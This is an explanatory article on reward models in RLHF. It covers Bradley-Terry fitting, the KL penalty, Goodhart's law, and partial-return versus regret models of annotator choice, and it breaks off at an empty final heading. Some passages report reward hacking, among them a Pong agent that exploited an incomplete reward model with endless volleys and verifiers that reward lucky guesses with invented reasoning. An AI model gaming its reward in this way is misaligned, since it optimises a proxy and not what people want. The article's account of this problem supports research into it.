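# Reward models as proxies for human preferences in RLHF

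## How RLHF turns human comparisons into a training objective

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements when nobody can write down a rule for what counts as a good result. People compare pairs of the system's outputs and pick the better one. Developers then fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those picks by giving each output a score, and they train the system to produce outputs that score highly. The method became widely known through ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in late 2022.

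In reinforcement learning, a system tries things, receives a numerical reward for each attempt, and shifts towards whatever earned more. In an Atari game, the rules supply the reward. No comparable rules exist for scoring how faithful a summary is or how tactful an answer is, and paying a person to score every attempt would cost far too much. The reward model provides the score instead. Its score is a proxy objective, because developers train the system to raise it in the hope of getting more of what people want, which is the true objective.

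### Origins

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) introduced the modern form of the method, training simulated robots and Atari players without showing them the true reward. Annotators watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose between them. On the robot tasks, 700 comparisons brought the system close to what ordinary reinforcement learning achieved with the true reward. Another 900, which took a person less than an hour, taught a simulated hopping robot to do backflips, a task for which no reward function existed. Annotators compared clips instead of giving them absolute scores because people found it much easier to be consistent when comparing.

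*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to language, using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. 5,000 comparisons were enough to train the model to continue text in a cheerful or descriptive style, and people preferred the tuned model to the untuned one 86% of the time. Summarisation took 60,000 comparisons. The summarisation models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and annotators liked that, perhaps because some of them used copying as a quick check for accuracy.

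A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues supervised their annotators more closely and got better summaries (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020). People preferred the output of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger trained only to imitate such summaries. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues then applied the method to a wide range of instructions (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Their annotators preferred the smallest of the resulting InstructGPT models to GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many parameters.

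### States, actions and values

An agent moving across a grid to a goal square illustrates the basic terms of reinforcement learning. The agent's current square is the *state*, a move to a neighbouring square is an *action*, and the *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each move on each square. Every move earns a reward of −1, and the run ends at the goal. The *return* is the sum of rewards from now until the end, so an agent that reaches the goal in three more moves has a return of −3.

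The *state value* of a square is the return to expect from it under a given policy. A policy that takes a five-move detour from that same square has a state value of −5 there; the optimal state value, which assumes the best possible behaviour, is −3. The *optimal advantage* compares a single action with the best one available in the same state:

$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

Here $V^*(s)$ is the optimal state value and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ and behaving optimally afterwards. A step towards the goal gives a reward of −1 and leaves two more moves, for a return of −3, so its advantage is 0. A step away also gives −1 but leaves four more moves, for a return of −5, so its advantage is −2. The optimal advantage is never positive because no action has a higher return than the best one.

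*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar grid to question how annotators compare behaviours. Two moves towards the goal and two moves away from it both collect a reward of −2, and it is an open question whether a person comparing them responds to the reward collected (the partial return) or to the shortfall from the best behaviour (the regret).

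For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. However, the reward arrives only when the response is complete. Ouyang and colleagues therefore describe their setting as a bandit, a problem with one decision and one reward, in which the whole response is a single action. The model responds to a prompt, the reward model scores the response, and the episode ends.

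### Fitting the reward model

An annotator reads a prompt $x$ and two responses, $y_A$ and $y_B$. The reward model is usually a language model whose final layer has given way to one that outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$. To learn from the annotator's choice, developers need some assumption about how scores produce choices, and this assumption is the preference model. The standard one goes back to the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952:

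$$P(y_A \succ y_B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_A)}}{e^{r(x,y_A)} + e^{r(x,y_B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_A) - r(x,y_B)\big)$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If $y_A$ scores 2 and $y_B$ scores 1, the difference is 1 and $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, so the annotator should pick $y_A$ about 73% of the time. Christiano and colleagues compare this with Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other.

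Fitting runs the formula backwards. The choices are known and the scores are not, so training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. With $y_w$ for the response the annotator preferred, $y_l$ for the other and $\theta$ for the parameters of the reward model, it minimises the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

If the annotator in the example picks $y_A$, the loss is $-\ln 0.73 \approx 0.31$. If she picks $y_B$, the less likely choice, the loss is $-\ln 0.27 \approx 1.31$. The gradient with respect to the gap between the scores is also larger in that case, with a magnitude of 0.73 compared with 0.27 for $y_A$.

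The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Scores of 12 and 11 fit the annotator's choice as well as 2 and 1, so the zero point is arbitrary. Because annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, it is arbitrary for each prompt separately. Ouyang and colleagues adopt the convention of shifting the scores so that demonstrations written by their annotators average zero.

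In "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback", annotators ranked four to nine responses at once, which saved effort because a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Pairs from the same prompt are strongly correlated, and when all the pairs were shuffled into one large dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. Keeping all pairs from one prompt together in training solved this.

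### Training the policy

The policy starts as a language model already trained to imitate good responses. InstructGPT's was trained on about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations. A frozen copy of this model serves as the reference policy. The policy then writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable in small steps. All three of the language-model studies above used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for this. This stage runs largely without human input. For summarisation, Ziegler and colleagues used 60,000 human judgements, while each training run had two million episodes, each consisting of a prompt and a response.

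What the policy maximises is the score minus a penalty for drifting away from the reference:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[\, r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \,\right]$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives to response $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, and $\beta$ sets how strongly drift from the reference is penalized. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If a response has 100 tokens, each 10% more probable under the policy than under the reference, the logarithm is $100 \times \ln 1.1 \approx 9.5$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is about 0.95, which reduces a score of 2 to 1.05.

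Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps its responses close to those the reward model was trained on. In their style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, since annotators judged only style.

The size of $\beta$ determines how strongly the ideal policy favors higher-scoring responses. The exact solution to the objective is a policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}$. If there are only two possible responses, equally likely under the reference, with scores 2 and 1, then at $\beta = 1$ the ideal policy gives the better one 73% of the time, which is also how often annotators pick it. At $\beta = 0.1$ the odds become $e^{10}$, or roughly 22,000 to 1. A small $\beta$ can therefore turn a mild preference, or a mild error in the score,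 into near-certainty.

### The chain of substitutions

RLHF connects what people want to an optimised policy through annotators' choices, a preference model that interprets those choices, and a fitted reward model. Each link replaces something that can't be measured with something that can.

RLHF uses annotators' choices to stand in for what people want. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to judge responses to prompts that mostly came from other people, so the contractors had to guess what those people meant. The researchers acknowledge that the result reflects the preferences of these contractors and of the researchers who instructed them, rather than human values more broadly. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Even higher agreement would not show that their judgments were right, since annotators who share a shortcut, such as trusting copied sentences,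 will agree and still reward the wrong thing.

RLHF uses an assumed formula to model how annotators choose, whatever their actual reasons. If one person picks a response for its accuracy, another picks one for its length, and a third misclicks, the Bradley-Terry model treats all three choices as noisy evidence of a single hidden score. Christiano and colleagues made a different assumption, that annotators answer at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes even when the better option is obvious. Under that assumption, if two responses have scores of 2 and 1, the probability that an annotator picks the higher-scoring one is 0.71 instead of 0.73, and it never exceeds 0.95, however large the gap in scores. The same choices therefore produce different fitted scores. When behaviour unfolds over many steps, the formula also needs a quantity to compare, and Knox and colleagues observe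 that nearly all the work they review uses the sum of the rewards in each segment.

A neural network fitted to a limited set of comparisons then replaces the hidden score. Ouyang and colleagues tested their reward models by splitting the annotators into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices of annotators they had learned from and 69.6% of the choices of the rest. Annotators agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so this accuracy looks close to the highest one could expect. But the comparisons came mostly from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning, so the figures are little evidence of how accurate the reward models would be on responses from a policy trained for a long time to maximize the score.

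In the last step, the language model is trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, as a proxy for responses people would approve of. Until then, errors in the reward model's scores don't affect the language model's behaviour. Training now reinforces high-scoring responses, whether they are good or the reward model has overrated them.

### Goodhart's law

Economists encountered the same problem well before machine learning researchers did. Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, wrote in a 1975 article on British monetary policy that a statistical regularity is liable to break down once policymakers use it to steer the economy. The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from a 1997 paper on university audits by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who drew on Keith Hoskin's account of Goodhart's idea.

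Among the responses that annotators compared, a reward model's score correlates with quality. Optimisation can weaken this correlation by moving the policy towards responses that were rare or absent in the comparisons, where nothing ensures that high scores still indicate good quality. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines a reward as misspecified whenever the proxy $\tilde r$ fails to rank outputs as the true objective $r^*$ would. It also defines a "proxy gap", $r^* - \tilde r$. The ranking definition is safer for RLHF because the zero point of a Bradley-Terry score is arbitrary, so a large gap may be harmless.

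In an early case from 2017, Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, and their agent for the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any. It kept up extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward, and the agent maximised that part. They remedied this by continuing to collect comparisons as the agent's behaviour changed.

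Goodhart's law doesn't specify how much optimisation is too much. In Stiennon and colleagues' experiments, summaries improved when the policy optimised the learned score. Measurement is needed to find the point at which overoptimisation begins and further optimisation makes the summaries worse.

### Learned rewards and programmed rewards in 2026

RLHF is now one of the kinds of reinforcement learning used to train language models. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook he was still revising in September 2026, divides the training that follows pretraining into three parts: instruction tuning on example responses, preference tuning, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the third, a program computes the reward, for instance by running unit tests on code or checking the final answer to a maths problem. RLHF is the dominant method of preference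 tuning, which Lambert describes as mostly about style and preferences that are hard to quantify. Some developers also tune preferences with direct methods, which fit the policy to comparisons without a separate reward model, and some have another AI model make the comparisons.

The technical report *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes training a model with 11 billion active parameters, using verifiers for checkable tasks and a learned reward model for the rest. The reward model is itself a reasoning model. It compares a response with a fixed reference response and outputs its confidence that the response would win, minus a length penalty. It still learns from pairwise preferences, with a log-sigmoid loss much like the one above.

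Programmed rewards are proxies as well. A verifier that checks only the final answer gives full marks to a lucky guess with invented reasoning, as Wang and colleagues point out. A larger limitation is that most of what people ask for has no verifier. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) varies the training prompts and the source of reward independently. Training on chat prompts with a reward model improved maths and code nearly as much as training on maths with a verifier. On open-ended requests, the gains from the verifier levelled off regardless of the training prompts, and further improvement required a reward model. The experiments used small models, single responses and no extended reasoning. AI judges scored the open-ended answers, so some of the reward model's advantage could reflect preferences it shares with the judges.

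## Two models of what a choice reveals: partial return and regret

What a reward model can learn from an annotator's choice between two clips depends on whether she chose by partial return or by regret. Partial return is still the usual assumption, as Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) note in *SP3O*. Knox and colleagues proposed regret as the alternative.

### Partial return

A segment $\tau$ has $n$ steps. It starts in state $s_0$ and ends in state $s_n$, and step $t$ earns the reward $r_t$. Its partial return is the sum

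$$R(\tau) = r_0 + r_1 + \dots + r_{n-1}$$

The standard model puts the difference between two partial returns through the logistic function $\sigma$:

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \sigma\big(R(\tau_1) - R(\tau_2)\big)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a sum of rewards in place of a single score. The two segments normally have the same number of steps. The formula includes only the rewards within the segments, so it makes no difference whether a segment leaves the agent in a good or hopeless position.

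The omission matters most in tasks where the reward stays constant until the end. Knox and colleagues give chess, go and football as examples, along with any task where the goal is to finish quickly. A chess player who throws away her queen and a player who captures his opponent's queen both receive zero reward over those moves, so the standard model predicts that annotators comparing the two clips will split evenly.

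On the grid, too, an agent that starts three moves from the goal has a partial return of −2 whether it takes two steps towards the goal or two steps away, so the predicted probability of choosing either path is $\sigma(0) = 0.5$. Knox and colleagues suspect that most readers will prefer the agent that approaches the goal.

In another of their examples, the clip with the higher partial return looks like the wrong choice. In the first clip, a car drives at high speed towards a brick wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the second, a car already close to a crash swerves and escapes with a scrape. Suppose the reward is −5 for a scrape and −100 for a crash. The first clip has a partial return of 0 because nothing bad has happened yet, while the second has −5. An annotator who follows partial return should pick the first clip with probability $\sigma(5)$, or more than 99% of the time.

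### Regret with predictable outcomes

Regret compares the best return available before a step with the best return still available after it, counting the reward that the step earned. When each action has only one possible result, the regret of a step is

$$V^*(s_t) - \big[r_t + V^*(s_{t+1})\big]$$

where $V^*$ is the optimal state value. Three moves from the goal, a step away has a regret of $-3 - (-1 - 4) = 2$, for one move wasted and another to undo it, and a step towards the goal has a regret of 0.

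The regret of a segment is the sum over its steps. Each intermediate state value appears twice in that sum, once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so only the first and last survive:

$$\text{regret}_d(\tau) = V^*(s_0) - \big[R(\tau) + V^*(s_n)\big]$$

The subscript $d$ stands for deterministic. In the lecture slides *Models of human preference for learning in sequential tasks*, Knox describes the bracketed term as the best possible return from the start state, given the segment. Regret is the best return the agent could have had from the start state minus this quantity.

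Lower regret is better, so the choice formula reverses the order of subtraction:

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \sigma\big(\text{regret}(\tau_2) - \text{regret}(\tau_1)\big)$$

On the grid, the agent that walks away ends five moves from the goal, so its regret is $-3 - (-2 - 5) = 4$. The agent that approaches the goal ends one move from it, so its regret is $-3 - (-2 - 1) = 0$. The annotator should therefore pick the approaching agent with probability $\sigma(4) \approx 0.98$. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) gives the same regrets for its drawing of this example.

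Regret also reverses the ranking of the two cars. The car heading for the wall started in a safe state with a value of 0 and ended with a crash worth −100 ahead of it, so its regret is 100. If a scrape was the best possible outcome for the other car, it started in a state with a value of −5, received a reward of −5 and ended in a safe state with a value of 0, so its regret is 0.

This comparison depends on judging each driver against what was possible when the clip began. A driver who makes a small error on an empty road has more regret than one who handles a dangerous situation as well as possible and still scrapes a door, but an annotator might prefer the clip of the empty road. Knox and colleagues thought it plausible that people ignore the starting position, so they also defined an *expected return* model, which scores a segment by $R(\tau) + V^*(s_n)$ and omits the value of the starting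 state.

### Regret with random outcomes

The deterministic formula above fails when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 1 and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of paying 100. Buying it has an expected return of −0.9, so the best decision is not to buy, which returns 0. A buyer who wins nets 99, and the formula gives her a regret of $0 - 99 = -99$. By this measure she did far better than optimal, although she made a bad decision and got lucky.

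Knox and colleagues correct this by measuring the luck in each step and taking it out. The luck is the difference between how things turned out and what the action was worth on average:

$$\big[r_t + V^*(s_{t+1})\big] - Q^*(s_t, a_t)$$

For the winning ticket, the luck is $99 - (-0.9) = 99.9$. Adding it to the deterministic regret of −99 gives a regret of 0.9. For a losing ticket, the deterministic regret is 1 and the luck is −0.1, so the regret is also 0.9, because buying the ticket was an equally bad decision whether or not it won.

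In the general formula, the terms for what actually happened cancel:

$$\text{regret}(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big] = -\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} A^*(s_t,a_t)$$

Regret is thus the negative of the summed optimal advantage. It is zero if every action in the segment was optimal and positive otherwise, regardless of chance. If nothing is random, the luck term is zero, so the formula gives the same values as the earlier one. The choice formula is unchanged.

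An annotator who compares a winning ticket with a decision not to buy picks the winner almost every time if she follows partial return, since $\sigma(99)$ is very close to 1. If she follows regret, she picks the winner with probability $\sigma(-0.9)$, or about 29% of the time.

### When the two models agree

The two models make identical predictions when nothing is random, both segments start in the same state, and both run until the task is over. The starting values then cancel and the value of a finished task is zero, which leaves only the difference in partial return. For example, a three-move route and a five-move route from the same square to the goal have partial returns of −3 and −5 and regrets of 0 and 2. The difference is 2 in both cases, so both models predict that the shorter route will be chosen with probability $\sigma(2) \approx 0.88$. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025)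 point out in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that most language-model training concerns single-step decisions, where the differences between preference models effectively disappear.

This matters to researchers who simulate annotators instead of hiring them. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares whole trajectories by their summed reward, on the grounds that labelling short segments this way produces choices that don't match human judgements. Comparing whole trajectories makes credit assignment harder, because one choice between two long runs gives little indication of which step made the difference.

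### Identifiability

Besides how well a preference model describes people, we can ask how much their choices would reveal if they followed it exactly. Suppose annotators compare every possible pair of $n$-step segments infinitely often. Developers then search all reward functions for those that best fit the choices, using the same preference model that the annotators followed. Knox and colleagues call the preference model identifiable if, for every task and every segment length, every best-fitting reward function has the same optimal policies as the one behind the choices.

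The definition doesn't require developers to recover the exact reward function. Doubling all rewards, for instance, leaves the best behaviour unchanged. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) notes that the reward function behind a given set of feedback is in general not unique, so the useful requirement is agreement on the optimal policies.

Knox and colleagues prove that regret is identifiable. In plain steps, the proof runs as follows.

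1. With unlimited data, a best-fitting reward function reproduces the frequency of every choice exactly. The true reward function does this, and the loss is at its lowest only when predicted and observed frequencies match.
2. A segment made up entirely of optimal actions has a regret of zero, and every other segment has positive regret. Annotators therefore pick a fully optimal segment over a flawed one more than half the time, and split evenly between two fully optimal ones.
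3. The fully optimal segments are thus the ones that no other segment beats more than half the time. Since the learned and the true reward functions predict the same frequencies, they agree on which segments these are.
4. Every optimal action occurs in at least one such segment, because the data include the segment that begins with that action and continues optimally. No suboptimal action occurs in any of them. These segments therefore give the optimal actions in each state, and a policy is optimal exactly when it uses only those actions.

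The proof needs only that annotators choose the segment with lower regret more than half the time, and choose each segment equally often when their regret is equal. It therefore doesn't depend on the logistic curve, and it also covers annotators who never make a mistake.

The theorem concerns the information in the choices, not the computation needed to extract it. To compute a partial return, developers add up the rewards in a segment. To compute a regret, they need the optimal state values, which change with every candidate reward function, so in principle they have to solve the whole task again at each step of the fitting. Knox and colleagues approximated these values by first calculating how much of each reward component (for a vehicle on a grid, such things as coins, road surface and collisions) each policy in a fixed collection would accumulate from each state. A candidate reward function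 assigns a weight to each component, and the highest weighted total that any policy in the collection achieves from a state serves as the estimate of that state's optimal value. The estimate is too low whenever the collection lacks a good policy for that reward function.

### Where partial return loses information

Step 2 of the proof fails for partial return because a segment of optimal actions need not have the highest sum of rewards, as in the scraped car example. Knox and colleagues identify three settings in which this kind of mismatch leaves the best policy undetermined even with unlimited data.

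#### Choices without noise

An agent can take a safe action, which always gives a reward of 0, or a risky one, which wins or loses with equal probability. A loss gives a reward of −10. If a win gives 11, the risky action's average reward is 0.5, and the agent should take it. If a win gives 9, the average is −0.5, and the agent should take the safe action.

An annotator who follows partial return and never errs prefers a win to the safe result and the safe result to a loss, whether a win pays 11 or 9. Because her choices are the same in both cases, no number of them will reveal which action is better. If she follows regret, her choices depend on the payoff. With a win of 11, she prefers the risky action to the safe one even when it loses, and she is indifferent between winning and losing. With a win of 9, she prefers the safe action to either outcome of the risky one.

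Knox and colleagues relate this to the utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. A ranking of outcomes shows only their order. Learning how much better one outcome is than another requires seeing choices between gambles, and an annotator who judges decisions is in effect making such choices.

The annotator's mistakes can supply the missing information. Under the logistic formula, the annotator wrongly picks the safe result over a win of 11 about once in 60,000 comparisons, and over a win of 9 about once in 8,100. Unlimited data would reveal this difference, but the learned attitude to risk would then depend on how often rare errors occur and on the assumption that they follow the logistic curve exactly. Knox and colleagues consider it undesirable to rely on noise of such a specific form.

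They also tested the point on small random grids with simulated annotators, who labelled 3,000 pairs of segments per grid. A safe exit gave a reward of 50, and risky exits gave one of two rewards with equal probability. Each test used the same preference model to generate the choices and to learn from them. When the risky exits gave 1,000 or −50, taking the risk was the better policy on average, but learning with partial return did not come close to that policy on any of ten grids, with or without noise in the choices. When they gave 100 or −1,000, partial return failed on all ten grids without noise and succeeded on all ten with it. Learning with regret succeeded on every grid in both cases, with or without noise.

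The problem can also arise in tasks without chance. Suppose an agent can leave a room in one step with a reward of −10, or take a longer route of two steps. If each step of the longer route has a reward of −4, the total is −8 and the longer route is better. If each step has a reward of −6, the total is −12 and the quick exit is better. An annotator who compares single steps by their reward always prefers a step of the longer route, whichever route is better overall. Comparing longer segments doesn't solve this in general, because Knox and colleagues show how to build such a task for any fixed segment length.

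#### A constant added to the reward

If every reward on the grid increases by 2, the reward for each move changes from −1 to 1, and the best policy is to wander forever without reaching the goal. The partial returns of the two segments change from −2 and −2 to 2 and 2, so the predicted probability of choosing either one is still 50%. Adding a constant $c$ to every reward adds $nc$ to the partial return of every $n$-step segment, so the difference between any two of them doesn't change. Both reward functions therefore fit the annotators' choices equally well, although one leads the agent to the goal and the other keeps it away. Noise in the choices doesn't help distinguish the two functions, because the shift leaves every choice probability unchanged.

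The shift is harmless if every run of a task lasts equally long, because it then adds the same amount to every policy's return. This is the case in RLHF on single responses, so the arbitrary zero point of the reward model doesn't matter there. In other settings, researchers often force a task to last a fixed number of steps, and Knox and colleagues suspect they do so partly because of this weakness of partial return.

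They propose their own repair: setting the reward after a task ends to zero and including segments in which the task ends early. A two-step segment that reaches the goal on its first move then contains one real reward and one zero. Adding 2 to each real reward raises that segment's partial return by 2 but raises an unfinished segment's by 4, so the two reward functions now predict different choices. The repair assumes that annotators place no value on the time after the task ends. Someone who thinks that a robot can start another job once it has finished would value that time.

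No repair is needed under the regret model. When wandering is the best policy, stepping onto the goal is a mistake, so annotators who choose by regret would prefer segments that keep wandering.

In tests on 100 randomly generated grids with deterministic outcomes, leaving out the early endings hurt learning with partial return but had no apparent effect on learning with regret. With the early endings included, regret did moderately better. From 30 simulated comparisons, it led to near-optimal policies on 83 grids, compared with 73 for partial return. From 3,000 comparisons, it did so on 96, compared with 91. Here too, each preference model learned from choices it had generated itself, so these results show how informative the choices are, not how people choose.

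#### The discount factor in one-step segments

In many tasks, later rewards count for less than immediate ones. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. Suppose one action earns 1 and ends the task, while a second earns 0 now and 2 on the next step. The second action is better at $\gamma = 0.9$, where it is worth 1.8, but worse at $\gamma = 0.4$, where it is worth 0.8.

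In a segment of one step, the partial return is the immediate reward, and $\gamma$ drops out. The annotator compares rewards of 1 and 0 and prefers the impatient action, whatever $\gamma$ she has in mind. Developers must pick a discount factor without guidance from the data, and their choice can determine which policy is best. Regret includes the value of what follows, even when the segment has only one step. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the impatient action has a regret of 0.8 and the patient one has 0. At $\gamma = 0.4$, the regrets are 0 and 0.2, so the annotator's preference flips, as it should. Chat training also uses one-step segments.

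### What regret assumes about annotators

The theorem is useful only to the extent that its model of the annotator is accurate. The regret and partial return models both assume that people choose with logistic noise, which economists and psychologists call the Luce-Shepard choice rule and use widely. The proof of identifiability does not depend on this assumption, but developers need some formula for the noise to fit a reward model to a finite set of choices, and they usually use this one.

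The regret model also assumes that annotators can recognise optimal behaviour. Knox and colleagues concede that this is less true of annotators with less expertise. They compare it with the common assumption in imitation learning that the demonstrations a system learns from are optimal or nearly so. Assmus and colleagues go further and argue that an annotator who doesn't know the optimal policy can't meaningfully estimate how far a segment falls short of it. For example, a beginner watching two chess masters couldn't tell how far either one's moves were from the best play.

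Assmus and colleagues use a model that assumes less about the annotator. She adds the reward in the segment to her estimate of how well the policy she is watching would do from there on, and that estimate may be wrong by a limited amount. This resembles the bootstrapped return model, which also relies on the annotator's own estimate of what comes next. It still accounts for the grid example, since an agent that is approaching the goal looks likely to reach it. But a clip of a few seconds may give her little evidence of how the policy will continue, so her task is still hard.

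Finally, the regret model assumes that annotators judge decisions and disregard luck. An annotator who fits this model would rate a lottery winner lower for having bought a ticket. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that their training and the question they are asked affect which they judge.

For annotators who judge by results, the deterministic formula turns out to be the better fit, because it leaves luck in. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues treat it as a preference model in its own right, which they call *change in expected return*:

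$$\Delta(\tau) = \big[R(\tau) + V^*(s_n)\big] - V^*(s_0)$$

This is deterministic regret with its sign reversed, so it makes the same predictions as regret when nothing is random. The predictions differ for the lottery ticket, where the winner scores 99, the loser −1 and the person who didn't buy 0.

To separate the two models, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues designed a grid where a vehicle that enters one tunnel comes out of another at random. Entering a tunnel is a good decision far from the goal, because it could make the trip much shorter, but a bad decision close to the goal. If a vehicle enters a tunnel near the goal and happens to come out even nearer, its expected return goes up although the decision was poor. The researchers also worded a question to suit each model: "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret, and "Which path do you prefer to start with?" for change in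 expected return.

Judging by results loses information. Knox and colleagues note that the deterministic formula has the same weakness as partial return when outcomes are random and choices have no noise. In the example of the safe and risky actions, an annotator who follows change in expected return still ranks a win above the safe result and the safe result above a loss, whether a win pays 11 or 9, so the rankings don't distinguish between the two payoffs.

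Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that developers could collect separate sets of choices, each made under a different preference model. Choices based on partial return would show that winning the lottery is better than losing it, while those based on regret would show that buying the ticket was a mistake. A learning algorithm could then use both facts.

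## Annotators with false beliefs or a partial view

Someone who judges a few moves of a chess game usually has an expectation of how the game will continue, which may be wrong. The partial return model of preferences leaves out this expectation, and the regret model treats it as correct. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) proposes a model in which annotators' choices depend on their expectations, which can be false.

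### Bootstrapped return

The model scores a segment by its *bootstrapped return*, which is the partial return plus the annotator's own estimate of the reward still to come:

$$R(\tau) + V(s_n)$$

The logistic function again turns the difference between two scores into a choice probability. The annotator's estimate $V$ can be any function of the state, and developers fit it to the choices together with the reward function. Knox and colleagues' expected return model is the special case in which $V$ equals the optimal state value $V^*$.

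Marklund and Van Roy give the example of a robot that should reach a treasure on a grid as fast as possible, with a small penalty for each step. One clip shows a single step to the left, with a partial return of −1, and the other shows a longer move, with a partial return of −2. Suppose, for concreteness, that the grid is a row of seven squares, with the robot on the second and the treasure on the seventh, and that the longer clip shows two steps to the right. The annotator wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot that leaves on the left reappears on the right. She therefore thinks the left clip ends one step from the treasure, when it ends six steps away. The right clip ends three steps away.

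If she chooses by partial return, she picks the left clip with probability $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, whatever she believes about the grid. If she chooses by bootstrapped return, the left clip scores $-1 - 1 = -2$ and the right clip $-2 - 3 = -5$, so she picks the left one with probability $\sigma(3) \approx 0.95$. (The reward for the treasure is the same in both scores and cancels.) If she had known about the wall, the scores would have been $-7$ and $-5$, and she would have picked the right clip with probability $\sigma(2) \approx 0.88$. Regret gives the same probabilities as bootstrapped return here because both clips start on the same square.

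Developers draw different conclusions from the annotator's choice depending on whether they fit regret or bootstrapped return. Developers who fit regret know that the grid has a wall and assume that she knows it too. They can explain her preference for the step to the left only by inferring a large reward at the left end, and a robot trained on that reward will push against the wall. Partial return leads to a similar error because it has no separate term for what she expects to gain by reaching the left end, so it attributes her preference to the reward.

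Developers who fit bootstrapped return can use $V$ to represent those hopes. Comparisons between clips that end on the same square help separate $V$ from the rewards, because $V$ cancels. For instance, if the annotator prefers a short route to the left end over a long one, she must think that each step carries a penalty. The fitted reward function then contains the step penalty and the reward for the treasure, so a robot trained on it in the real grid goes right.

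### The alignment theorem

What developers ultimately need is the annotator's ranking of entire futures, which may go on forever and depend on chance. Nobody can show her such futures, so Marklund and Van Roy ask when her choices between short clips reveal how she would rank them. They assume two axioms:

1. *Reward representation.* Some reward function expresses her ranking. She prefers one future to another exactly when its expected total reward is higher, in the limit where later rewards count as much as immediate ones.
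2. *Alignment.* She has some fixed picture of how the agent and the world behave. She prefers one clip to another exactly when she prefers the future that begins with that clip and continues according to her picture. The picture may be false, but in it the starting state must have no effect on how often each state occurs in the long run.

Under these axioms, some pair $(r, V)$ reproduces all her preferences between clips, and in every such pair, $r$ also ranks entire futures as she would. Developers can therefore discard $V$ and train on $r$. The proof constructs one such pair, in which her beliefs about the future affect the reward only through a constant, the average reward per step that she expects in the long run. Subtracting a constant from every reward can change the best policy in a task that ends early, as in the earlier grid, but it doesn't change the ranking of futures that never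 end.

The second axiom is restrictive. An annotator who thinks that a robot in a pit will stay there forever doesn't satisfy it, because she believes one bad step changes the long run. An annotator's beliefs also have to stay the same whatever the clips show. The theorem's guarantee holds despite false beliefs only if the annotator chooses by bootstrapped return. Marklund and Van Roy show that if she chooses by regret and is wrong about the best move, none of the three models is guaranteed to recover her goals, even from unlimited data.

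They tested the method with two simulated annotators on a grid of 25 squares. Both wanted the robot to reach the top right corner and stay there, but one believed that the grid wrapped around and so valued every corner highly. The annotators compared random three-step clips, choosing by bootstrapped return with logistic noise. The method learned the same reward function from both sets of choices. When the clips ended on different squares, it needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a lot for 25 squares. Learning was even slower when the annotators' estimates of the future were larger relative to the rewards, and faster when both clips ended on the same square. Since the simulated annotators followed the model exactly, the results don't show whether people do.

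### Annotators who cannot see everything

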